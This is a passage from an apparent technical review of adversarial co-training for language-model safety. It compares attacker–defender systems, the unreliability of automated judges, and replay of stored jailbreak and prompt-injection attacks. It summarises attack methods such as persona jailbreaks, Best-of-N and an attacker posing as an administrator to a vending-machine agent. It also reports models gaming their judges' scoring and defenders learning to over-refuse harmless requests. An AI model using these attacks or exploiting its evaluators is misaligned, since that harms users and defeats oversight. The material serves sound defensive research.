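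Whether the gibberish objection applies depends on how the judge scores replies. Under the points in the table above, a meaningless reply to a benign request would presumably earn full marks, because it is neither harmful nor a refusal. The defender may therefore learn to give poor answers. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that training on the game's reward alone can make open-ended conversation worse, which they address by adding ordinary training on examples of good answers.

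Leaving the zero-sum form also removes the basis for the bound *q* ≤ *d*, which relied on the attacker's gain being the defender's loss. In AdvGame, a prompt that reduces the defender to nonsense is bad for users but earns the attacker nothing, so training does not push the attacker to find it. The defender's ideal strategy is unaffected, because its best answer to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it.

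AdvGame's equilibrium is also unique, because the game penalizes both players for moving away from their original models. The same penalty weakens the safety guarantee. The best strategy under it multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*R*/*β*), where *R* is the answer's reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. All answers that were possible before therefore remain possible, including any unsafe ones.

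How much this matters depends on how often the judge picks the safe answer. AdvGame's judge compares pairs of answers, because language models are better at choosing between answers than at scoring them consistently. If it picks a safe answer over an unsafe one 73 per cent of the time, the safe answer's reward is higher by 1. With the paper's *β* of 0.1, the odds of the unsafe answer then fall by a factor of about 22,000. If the judge picks the safe answer only 52.5 per cent of the time, the odds fall by a factor of 2.7, and an unsafe answer that was originally as likely as the safe one still appears 27 per cent of the time. Comparisons also provide no fixed zero point, so the rule that safe answers score at least 0 has no direct equivalent.

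### When the judge is wrong

These guarantees concern the judge's scores. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender never gives an answer that the judge scores below 0. If the judge scores some kind of unsafe answer as safe, the defender can give that kind of answer without penalty.

Judge errors differ from the sampling noise in a PSRO payoff table. Playing more episodes reduces noise, but a judge that misreads an answer once will usually misread it again. Average accuracy is little comfort either, because the attacker chooses the prompts. Suppose that the judge misses a share *m* of the unsafe answers to some malicious prompt and scores them 0. The recorded average is then −*q*(1 − *m*), and the earlier bound becomes

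*q* ≤ *d*/(1 − *m*).

With a measured exploitability of 0.02, the limit on unsafe answers is 2 per cent if the judge catches them all. The limit rises to 4 per cent if the judge misses half of them and to 20 per cent if it misses nine in ten, and there is no limit if it misses them all.

*AdversaBench* (2026), an automated red-teaming benchmark, notes that a lenient judge misses real failures, while one that is too strict inflates their number. In the game, a judge that is too strict rewards the attacker for harmless responses and trains the defender to avoid good answers. If the judge sometimes marks refusals as unsafe, the theorem's assumption about refusal also fails.

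*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks four automated judges against 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. JailJudge scored 0.48 to 0.64 on a measure of how well it ranked harmful answers above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful could not fix the poor ranking.

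These figures measure performance on hard cases, so they do not mean that judges get half of all answers wrong. The researchers sent an answer to human labellers only if another automated judge had already flagged it as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The audit therefore provides little evidence about unsafe answers that the flagging judge missed. The hard cases still matter because an attacker trained on a judge's verdicts is likely to find them.

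The audit found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt and keeps the answer that the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Even if a judge wrongly flags only one harmless answer in 10,000, an attacker with 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

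Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the audit, each judge's accuracy was near chance overall and much lower on cases where every other judge was wrong. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. *AdversaBench*, which uses three judges and a fourth to break ties, warns that when most answers are failures, judges can agree often just because each labels most answers "fail". Their agreement may then be no higher than chance would predict.

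An error becomes more serious when it feeds back into training. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against the safeguards of a financial-services system. In one task, the attacker had to get a specific piece of personal data past a detector. The attacker could appear to win by leaving the data out or changing a digit, so the researchers rewarded it only if the exact data was present. In another task, a language model judged whether the system's reply had broken a particular policy. The researchers picked out 274 supposed successes in which the judge's explanation suggested that it had credited the wrong thing, and one of them confirmed that none had achieved the attacker's goal.

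They selected these cases for looking suspicious, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. It also doesn't show that the attacker had learned to cause them, because a judge can make mistakes that the attacker never exploits. The paper makes this distinction too. Showing learned exploitation would require evidence that the attacker produced more of these false successes as training went on.

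A different judge rejected 223 of the 274. A smaller judge agreed with the original judge's verdicts 52.7 per cent of the time before it was trained on them and 92.3 per cent afterwards. But the higher figure measures how well it copies the original judge, including its mistakes. Liu, Kemik and colleagues have not yet tested whether replacing the judge during training would produce a better attacker.

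## Training an attacker model and a defender model against each other

The theorems about equilibrium defenders describe where training would ideally end, but developers have usually hardened models in separate rounds. In the standard procedure, as Paulus and colleagues describe it, developers train an attacker model to write adversarial prompts, train the defender to resist them, and repeat until the results stop improving. MART, a multi-round automatic red-teaming method that Ge and colleagues published in 2023, was an early example. Wen and colleagues class it among methods whose attackers are partly fixed or work offline, so the defender may be training on attacks developed against an earlier version of itself.

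Co-training shortens the delay by having the attacker and the defender learn together or in short turns, each against the other's current version. In meta-solver terms, this puts all the weight on the newest opponent, so the method itself doesn't rule out the cycle from D1 to D3 and back. The systems below all use open-weight Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

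### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a seed request as an attack, then answers its own attack under different instructions. Half of the harmful seeds and half of the benign ones go to the defender unchanged, so it also trains on plain requests. In both roles the model reasons before it writes, and this reasoning stays hidden from the other role. A judge model, WildGuard, labels the request and the answer as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the answer is a refusal. These labels determine the two roles' opposed rewards.

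One set of weights therefore learns from opposing rewards. Liu and colleagues found it critical to standardise the rewards for each role separately, so that the training algorithm compares attacks with other attacks and answers with other answers.

Training on the game alone made the model safer but worse at conversation. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a large set of synthetic jailbreak prompts, from 74.2 to 27.2 per cent. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares its answers with those of a GPT-4 model, fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Adding ordinary training on good answers raised the win rate to 38.1 per cent, but also raised the attack success rate to 37.2 per cent.

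This final version answered 96.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that look like attacks, compared with 99.2 per cent before training. The Llama defender answered 93.6 per cent of these requests with private reasoning and only 52.8 per cent without it. Liu and colleagues also tested a rival defence, LLM-LAT, which resisted jailbreaks very well. But the Llama model trained with it answered only 0.4 per cent of XSTest, another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a low attack success rate is uninformative without a figure for over-refusal.

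Some attacks adapt to the model under test. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. X-Teaming spreads each attack over several turns of conversation, and Liu and colleagues gave it ten plans per request. It still succeeded on 66 per cent of requests, down from 76 per cent.

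### Two models and a judge that compares answers

In Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame, the attacker and defender are separate models. The attacker writes two versions of each seed request. For each version that keeps the original meaning, the defender writes two answers and a judge picks the better one. The judge then compares the two attack prompts using the better answer to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. Both models learn by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

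The models that generate this training text use a moving average of the weights from recent versions. Using the newest versions instead made training less stable and the defender less safe. This averaging resembles fictitious play only loosely, because it produces one blended network rather than a mixture of past strategies.

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AdvGame reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 69.6 to 8.5 per cent and of PAIR attacks from 45.0 to 7.2 per cent. The model answered 94.4 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 100 per cent before training. Its score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 55.5 to 61.3, but its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.1 to 64.5. Over-refusal was a much bigger problem on Llama, where the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent.

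AdvGame also did less well against GCG, an attack that searches for strings of characters, often unreadable ones. GCG succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time against AdvGame's Qwen defender and 23.4 per cent against Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues deliberately kept their attacker close to readable text because they think a separate filter should catch unreadable attacks.

Paulus and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With GRPO, the rewards fluctuated widely. Only 1.7 per cent of HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks succeeded against the resulting Llama defender, but it answered fewer than half of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. They acknowledge that better tuning might help.

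Another test replaced pairwise comparisons with individual scores. The rewards looked better during training, but the finished model was less safe and less capable, which suggests the models had learned to exploit the scoring.

AdvGame used far more compute than Self-RedTeam, its main baseline. Each AdvGame run could use up to 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for 48 hours), while Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam run on the same Qwen model took about 12 GPU-hours on the same type of hardware. Some of AdvGame's lead may therefore come from longer training.

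### Giving the attacker a head start

Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, and a defender learns little from an attacker it can easily beat. Wen and colleagues' MAGIC therefore starts by fine-tuning the attacker on 8,800 adversarial versions of harmful requests, which cover 20 rewriting strategies and include reasoning supplied by a stronger model. The fine-tuning data also includes 20,000 benign examples. The attacker and defender then take turns training with GRPO, with one frozen while the other trains.

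On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 70.1 to 19.8 per cent with little change in over-refusal or conversation quality. The 14-billion-parameter defender had a lower attack success rate, 7.6 per cent, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 38.1 to 31.0 per cent, and the share of XSTest's harmless requests it answered fell from 93.6 to 88.8 per cent.

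Qwen3Guard supplied both the rewards and most of the test verdicts, which probably makes the results look better than they are. Wen and colleagues tested the models twice on HarmBench's unrewritten requests, once with Qwen3Guard as the judge and once with GPT-4o. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to about 25 per cent of the requests under both judges. For the MAGIC defender, the rate was 1.9 per cent with Qwen3Guard and 13.4 per cent with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o test also used different software, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap.

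Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that GRPO can work well for co-training despite the instability in AdvGame. Their system, AdvGRPO, first trains an attacker against a frozen target, GPT-4.1. The best of these attackers, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with up to five turns per conversation, succeeded on 91 per cent of HarmBench requests. Willingness to attack is evidently not enough to achieve this, since a Llama model with its refusals disabled succeeded on only about 14 per cent.

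Co-training then starts from a single-turn version of this attacker, and training switches between the two models every ten updates. The attacker receives one score for the harm in the defender's answer and another for the quality of its own prompt. The defender's score measures harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on benign ones. The method standardises each type of score before combining them, because otherwise a score that varies little would have almost no influence. Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave the defender zero for switching to another script in response to an English request, which was an easy way to evade the judge.

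They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender against attackers of two sizes:

| Attacker used in training | Attack success on WildJailbreak (%) | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered (%) | Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.9 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | 31.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| 14 billion parameters | 21.2 | 88.8 | 93.6 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more often, so part of the improvement may be greater caution. Against DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, the two defenders reduced the attack success rate only from 39.3 per cent to 25.7 and 24.0 per cent. The paper suggests that the attackers had settled on too few kinds of attack.

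They repeated the training with individual components removed, running each version three times. Without the attacker's head start, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 32.1 per cent, compared with 21.8 for the full method. But the standard deviation across the three runs was 16.9 points without the head start and 5.4 with it, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Shorter turns are the main difference between co-training and the older practice of separate rounds, but shortening them further, from ten updates to one, gave 22.9 per cent, almost the same as the full method.

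### Whether the two roles should share weights

Paulus and colleagues object to Self-RedTeam's single model because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. They also worry that safety training could spill over to the attacker and make its attacks too mild. La Malfa and colleagues try to derive this second problem mathematically. Let *θ* be the shared weights, *J*_D the defender's average reward and *J*_A the attacker's. If the defender takes a training step of size *η* in the direction that most increases its own reward, the attacker's reward becomes approximately

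*J*_A(*θ*) + *η* ∇*J*_A(*θ*) · ∇*J*_D(*θ*).

The last term depends on how closely the two gradients align. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that updating one role also changes the other, and that the model may settle into defending against attacks it can already handle.

The formula does not establish this. The game is zero-sum (*J*_A = −*J*_D), so the two gradients always point in opposite directions and the last term is never positive. That term shows only that the attacker's score falls when the defender improves, which would also be true of two separate models.

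The effect specific to sharing is that the defender's step can change which attacks the model writes. If *g* is the direction of the defender's update, the log-probability of an attack prompt *a* changes by about

*η* ∇log *π*(*a*) · *g*,

where *π*(*a*) is the probability that the model writes *a* in its attacking role. With separate weights this change is zero. With shared weights it can be positive or negative, so a defensive update might suppress a good attack or make it more likely. The two roles also work under different instructions, which may limit the interference. How much it matters is an empirical question.

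La Malfa and colleagues' alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter for each role, so training one role can no longer alter the other's weights. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that modifies the model's behaviour, here between 0.9 and 3.3 per cent of the model's parameters.

The attacker tests used 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In the cross-play tests, each method's attacker faced the other method's defender. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two model sizes.

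| Attacker | Defender | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original Qwen model | 18 | 9 |
| Separate adapters | Original Qwen model | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | 6 | 6 |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam | 17 | 18 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the separate adapters produced stronger attackers, since both methods' attackers faced the same target. The cross-play results are weaker evidence for La Malfa and colleagues' other conclusion, that the shared-weight defender is more permissive, because both the attacker and the defender change between the last two rows. The adapter attackers were already 1.9 and 2.7 times as successful against the original model, which could account for most of the roughly threefold gap in cross-play. Comparing the defenders would require testing both against the same attacker.

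On fixed benchmarks, the adapters' advantage shrank as the models grew. These are the attack success rates on WildJailbreak, in per cent:

| Model size | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| 7 billion | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| 14 billion | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

The smallest model also kept more of its general ability when trained with adapters. Its average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests was 73.8 per cent, compared with 67.1 for Self-RedTeam and 74.5 for the original model. But this may be due to freezing the base model rather than giving each role its own adapter. Testing a version with one shared adapter would have separated the two effects.

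The main reasons to share one model between attacker and defender are lower hardware needs and more stable training. A single model needs only one set of weights in memory and one copy of the text-generation software. Liu and colleagues report that self-play took 44 to 48 per cent longer than training on a fixed set of requests and needed no extra GPU memory. They also moved from Llama to Qwen without changing the main training settings. Separate adapters also need little compute, and the largest run took five hours on three GPUs. However, they sometimes collapsed into nonsense such as endless exclamation marks, and the larger models needed careful tuning. Two full models avoid both the interference from sharing and the adapters' limited capacity, but they need more compute.

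AdvGame and MAGIC each use two full models and report better safety than Self-RedTeam. They also change the rewards, the judge and the training algorithm, so their results don't isolate the effect of separating the weights.

### How far the published scores can be compared

All five systems have results for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell gives the percentages before and after training, from that system's own paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

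| System | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 | 71.7 → 71.9 |
| AdvGame (DPO) | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 71.8 → 71.8 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 73.3 → 73.5 |
| AdvGRPO (14-billion attacker) | 85.9 → 21.2 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 | 73.5 → 73.3 |
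| Separate adapters | 89.7 → 75.6 | 99.2 → 98.8 | 91.2 → 88.4 | – |

The original model is the same in every row, yet the attack success rate against it ranges from 69.6 to 89.7 per cent. The papers used different judges and settings, and these differences alone can evidently shift the result by 20 points. Estimates for Self-RedTeam's trained defender vary even more. Liu and colleagues measured 48.9 per cent on WildJailbreak, Paulus and colleagues 41.1, Wen and colleagues 44.2, and La Malfa and colleagues 72.6.

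Comparing changes within a paper is therefore safer than comparing final scores across papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answer more of XSTest's harmless requests than AdvGame's do, but they copied AdvGame's scores from its paper. The original model scored 13 points higher in their tests than in that paper. Measured against the original model's score in each paper, AdvGame lost 1.2 points and AdvGRPO with the larger attacker lost 2.0, so the apparent advantage disappears.

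MMLU scores barely changed in any of the four papers that report them. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can keep its factual knowledge while getting much worse at conversation, as happened with Self-RedTeam before the extra training on good answers.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

The main claim for co-training is that an adaptive attacker produces a better defender than a fixed one. Three of the papers test this claim with different controls, and their results differ.

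Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a static set of requests. Both versions also trained on examples of good answers. These are the attack success rates in per cent, with HarmBench here referring to its ready-made jailbreaks:

| Model | WildJailbreak, static | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, static | HarmBench, self-play | DAN, static | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
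| Qwen, 3 billion | 65.5 | 53.9 | 19.3 | 17.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 56.6 | 48.9 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 50.5 | 37.2 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 25.9 | 21.4 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Self-play did clearly better on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds. The methods performed about equally on the other two benchmarks. A fifth model, a copy of Llama without its refusal training, did better with self-play on all three, so the benefit may be larger for a model that starts with few safeguards.

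The static set seems to have contained only plain requests. If so, self-play training differed from static training in two ways, since the defender saw rewritten attacks and the attacker also adapted. Training on a large static collection of jailbreaks might have provided much of the same benefit.

In a control experiment, Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to produce correctly formatted prompts. The defender trained against it was less safe than the one from full AdvGame and about equally capable. This supports training the attacker to attack well, but it cannot show whether the attacker must keep adapting once it does.

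Wen and colleagues come closest to testing that. They warmed up MAGIC's attacker as usual, then froze it throughout the defender's training. They also tried training the defender on plain harmful requests with no attacker. In a third version, they used the base model as the attacker without the warm-up. All figures are percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | AlpacaEval win rate |
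|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Base model as attacker | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

Attacks succeeded more often against full MAGIC than against any of the other three trained versions. However, it refused fewer harmless requests overall and stayed better at conversation than the other two versions with an attacker. On WildJailbreak alone, the version with a frozen attacker also had a slightly better balance between safety and refusals. Its attack success rate and share of harmless requests left unanswered add up to 21.1, compared with 23.0 for full MAGIC. But on XSTest, the defender trained against the frozen attacker refused more than three times as many harmless requests as full MAGIC.

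These versions may simply balance caution and helpfulness differently. A fairer test would adjust each version's refusal reward until all of them refused equally often, then compare their attack success rates.

None of the five papers computes an equilibrium mixture or reports exploitability in its main experiments. Liu and colleagues, Paulus and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues each prove a result about an equilibrium, but then train a single defender against the current attacker and score it on benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues train and score their defender the same way, but prove no equilibrium theorem. La Malfa and colleagues use cross-play to test two finished methods against each other, without training a new best response for either side.

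Wen and colleagues do test attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another, using 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improves at first, then the defender adapts and the results level off. They interpret this plateau as an equilibrium. But results also level off when the attacker's training fails to find an attack that exists, as would happen if the attacker in the earlier example never discovered A3.

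Their tests with other attack methods show that better attacks existed. They ran five automated attacks on the finished 7-billion-parameter MAGIC defender, with GPT-4o as the judge. PAIR succeeded on 25.3 per cent of HarmBench requests, and AutoDAN-Turbo, the most effective of the five, on 54.7 per cent. The subgame-perfect defender in their theorem would never have given an unsafe answer if the judge was right.

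## Populations and stored attacks in language-model red-teaming

Training against only the current opponent can cause problems for both models. The attacker may produce only a few kinds of attack that work and stop exploring others, while the defender may become vulnerable again to old attacks once they stop appearing in training. Each problem makes the other worse, since a defender trained on only a few kinds of attack gets no practice against the rest.

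Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, describe an attacker whose questions narrowed mostly to two topics when it was trained against a fixed model. Stealing accounted for 54.7 per cent of the questions and killing for 23.1 per cent.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, propose a formula for forgetting. Let *S* be the set of attacks that worked at training step *t*₀, and let ASRₜ(*x*) be the probability that the defender at step *t* answers attack *x* unsafely. Forgetting between *t*₀ and a later step *t* is

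*F*(*t*₀, *t*) = average over *x* in *S* of [ASRₜ(*x*) − ASRₜ₀(*x*)].

The defender has forgotten if *F* exceeds a small positive tolerance.

This definition misses much of what is ordinarily called forgetting, because its baseline is the attack's success rate when it still worked. In the table of three attacks and four defenders, A2 succeeds 70 per cent of the time against D1, 10 per cent against D2 and 40 per cent against D3. A developer who moves from D1 to D2 and then to D3 loses half the protection that D2 added against A2, but *F* from D1 to D3 is 40 − 70 = −30, which counts as an improvement. If the baseline were the lowest success rate so far, the result would be a loss of 30 points. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues report a simpler measure, the success rate of old attacks against the final defender.

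A developer can guard against both problems by keeping either the old opponent models or only the attacks they generated. Keeping the models is closer to double oracle, but keeping only the attacks uses far less memory.

### Populations on both sides

The gamified red-teaming solver (GRTS), built by Ma and colleagues, is the closest to a literal use of PSRO in red-teaming. It keeps a population of attackers and a population of defenders, all 3-billion-parameter language models. An attacker and a defender converse for three rounds. The first question comes from a collection of written prompts, and the attacker writes the other two. A toxicity model scores each answer, giving positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to safe ones. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

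Each iteration follows the usual PSRO loop and adds one model to each side. Each new model trains for about 20,000 conversations against the other side's mixture, and the meta-solver comes from the OpenSpiel library.

To counter narrowing, the new attacker *π* maximises

*U*(*π*, stored defenders) + *τ* × *f*(population with *π* added),

where *U* is the average payoff and *f* adds up the distances between every pair of attackers in the population. Each attacker is represented by a list of numbers that summarises the meaning of its output. The convergence proof requires the weight *τ* to shrink to zero, so that the new attackers eventually become ordinary best responses. The diversity scores in the experiments are cruder than this definition suggests, because they count short sequences of words that two texts share. An attacker can therefore raise its score by rephrasing the same trick.

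Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in units of the toxicity score. These values are lower bounds, as in any game with learned best responses. The success rate fell from 52 per cent to 1 per cent for the written opening prompts and ended at about 10 per cent for the later questions.

Some of this progress may have come from refusals. The toxicity score does not measure helpfulness, and the defenders often learned to say they were AI language models and decline. Ma and colleagues tried to filter out these refusals with a list of stop words, but the defenders learned other ways to refuse. The researchers also added a training term to preserve instruction-following. Since constant refusal can be an equilibrium strategy, a fall in exploitability does not show that the defender remained useful.

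For comparison, they trained an attacker against only the original defender and a defender against only the original attacker. The table gives average toxicity scores when these models played against members of the GRTS populations.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained against the original attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the original attacker | +7.43 |
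| Trained against the original defender | Original | +10.02 |
| Trained against the original defender | From the population | −6.90 |

The defender in the first two rows looked very safe until it was tested against an unfamiliar attacker. This is good evidence against training with one fixed opponent. It is weaker evidence about training with only the latest opponent, because neither baseline was trained against a series of improving opponents. A run that put all the weight on the newest model in each iteration would have shown whether the mixture of opponents mattered or only their improvement.

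Stored attackers from later iterations were also better at attacking other models, though most of the improvement came after the fifth iteration. Ma and colleagues tested the attackers on eight open-weight models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the third round of conversation, the attacker trained against one fixed defender succeeded 12 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight models. The attacker from the fifth GRTS iteration succeeded 14 per cent of the time, and the one from the twelfth 32 per cent.

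They conclude that red-teaming has the spinning-top shape described by Czarnecki and colleagues, because the variance of the payoffs rose during training and then fell. This is weak evidence for cycles, since attackers and defenders that steadily improve at different speeds, without cycling, can produce the same rise and fall. The success rates are evidence against cycles, because later attackers generally did better against any given defender and later defenders did better against any given attacker.

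The experiment is also small. During training, the models could write at most 50 tokens (a few dozen words) per turn, which rules out many of the long jailbreaks that work on current models. Nobody knows how many iterations a frontier model would need.

### One attacker against many defenders

OpenAI used a population in a much larger project, but without the payoff table. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, their prompt-injection attacker, against a varied set of defenders. One training episode goes as follows:

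1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place for the attack, such as a web page that the defender will read. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send out private data.
2. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it, usually several times.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing text that a real attacker could not reach.
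4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. Reinforcement learning then updates both models, rewarding the attacker for reaching its goal and the defender for resisting and finishing the task.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths helped, because a trick that beat one might fail against another, so the attacker had to probe each defender's weaknesses. The earlier test with nine frozen defenders fits this explanation, since attacks written for one did not always work on the others. Wallace and colleagues do not report how varied the attacks were with one defender compared with many, so the size of the effect is unknown.

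They also trained attackers against frozen defenders. These attackers did well against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to narrow their range of attacks. Both the variety of defenders and their continued learning therefore seem to matter.

A separate experiment tested whether a defender benefits from training against an attacker that also learns. A smaller GPT-5 model was trained as the defender against each of three attackers: a frozen model instructed to attack, the same frozen model with the ability to test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned during the run. The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to held-out direct prompt injections. But neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack. An attacker trained first and then frozen would have been a better control, and MAGIC's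 version of that test gave a mixed result.

The full GPT-Red run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. Its training opponents included earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. The resulting attacker could also attack systems it had not encountered in training. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and persuaded an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

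GPT-5.6 then trained on attacks that GPT-Red had generated, alongside its ordinary training. For the defender, this is closer to learning from a stored collection than to self-play. Wallace and colleagues set aside the stronger half of the attacks for testing and trained on the weaker half. They also held back whole datasets and one domain, agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50 per cent of attacks in each of these tests, and 89 per cent in the best one.

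In another held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. Its success rate fell steadily from the earlier models to GPT-5.6, against which fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. None of the competition's human-written attacks succeeded, although one was wrongly graded as a success. The clearest improvement was against text written to look like the defender's own reasoning, with resistance rising from 5.2 per cent of these attacks for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6.

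These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them came from the population. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways, and OpenAI did not train a version without GPT-Red's attacks for comparison. The 4 per cent figure also comes from an attacker that could revise its prompts against GPT-5.6 but had not been trained against it. KataGo's developers also cut the success rate of known attacks to almost nothing, but researchers then trained new attackers that beat the patched program. However, the exercise left out the safeguards around a deployed model, which would have made a real attack harder.

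### Replaying stored attacks

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Safety Self-Play (SSP), in which one model plays both attacker and defender. It keeps a pool of prompts that beat the defender and a pool of harmful goals for which the attacker failed to find a working prompt. Training mixes new games with cases from both pools. The replay priority of a stored case *i* is

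(1 − *r*ᵢ) + *c*√(ln *N* / (*n*ᵢ + 1)),

where *r*ᵢ is the model's latest reward on the case, between 0 and 1, *n*ᵢ is the number of times training has replayed it, *N* is the size of the pool and *c* is a constant. The first term favours cases that went badly. The second, a rule known as an upper confidence bound (UCB), favours cases that training has rarely revisited. After each replay, the new reward replaces the old one, and a case leaves the pool once its reward passes a threshold.

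Because language models sample their answers, a single good result can be luck. An attack that works 40 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing its next replay, and that one failure may be enough to remove it. Yu and colleagues designed DACE's replay rule to avoid this. DACE starts from the same alternating procedure as MAGIC, but stores successful attacks and gives each one two counts, *s* for replays in which it worked and *f* for replays in which it did not. A new attack starts with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. Its estimated threat is

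(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*),

which is 2/3 for a new attack and 1/2 after one failure. At the start of every round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, so old evidence gradually loses weight as the defender changes.

For each stored attack, DACE uses the attack's counts to draw a plausible threat level at random from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *f*. It then replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. An attack with a long record of success usually gets a high draw. Draws for an attack with little evidence vary widely, so it is sometimes replayed too. Each defender update uses these 32 attacks and 64 new ones.

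DACE deletes an attack when its estimated threat drops below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. A new attack therefore survives one failed replay but not two in quick succession. The defender writes four answers per replay, and the attack succeeds if any of them is unsafe. An attack that works on 10 per cent of individual attempts has about a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of failing a replay and a 43 per cent chance of failing two in a row. DACE's rule protects attacks from lucky refusals better than SSP's rule does, but it can still discard an attack that would be useful to someone with many attempts.

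Both rules resemble AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play, which gave more weight to opponents that often beat the learner. But the stored opponents here are individual prompts, which take up almost no space but cannot adapt to the defender as a stored attacker model could.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of SSP, one without replay and one with replay but without the UCB rule. The second version presumably chose stored cases at random. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over six attack methods.

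| Model | No replay | Replay without UCB | Replay with UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
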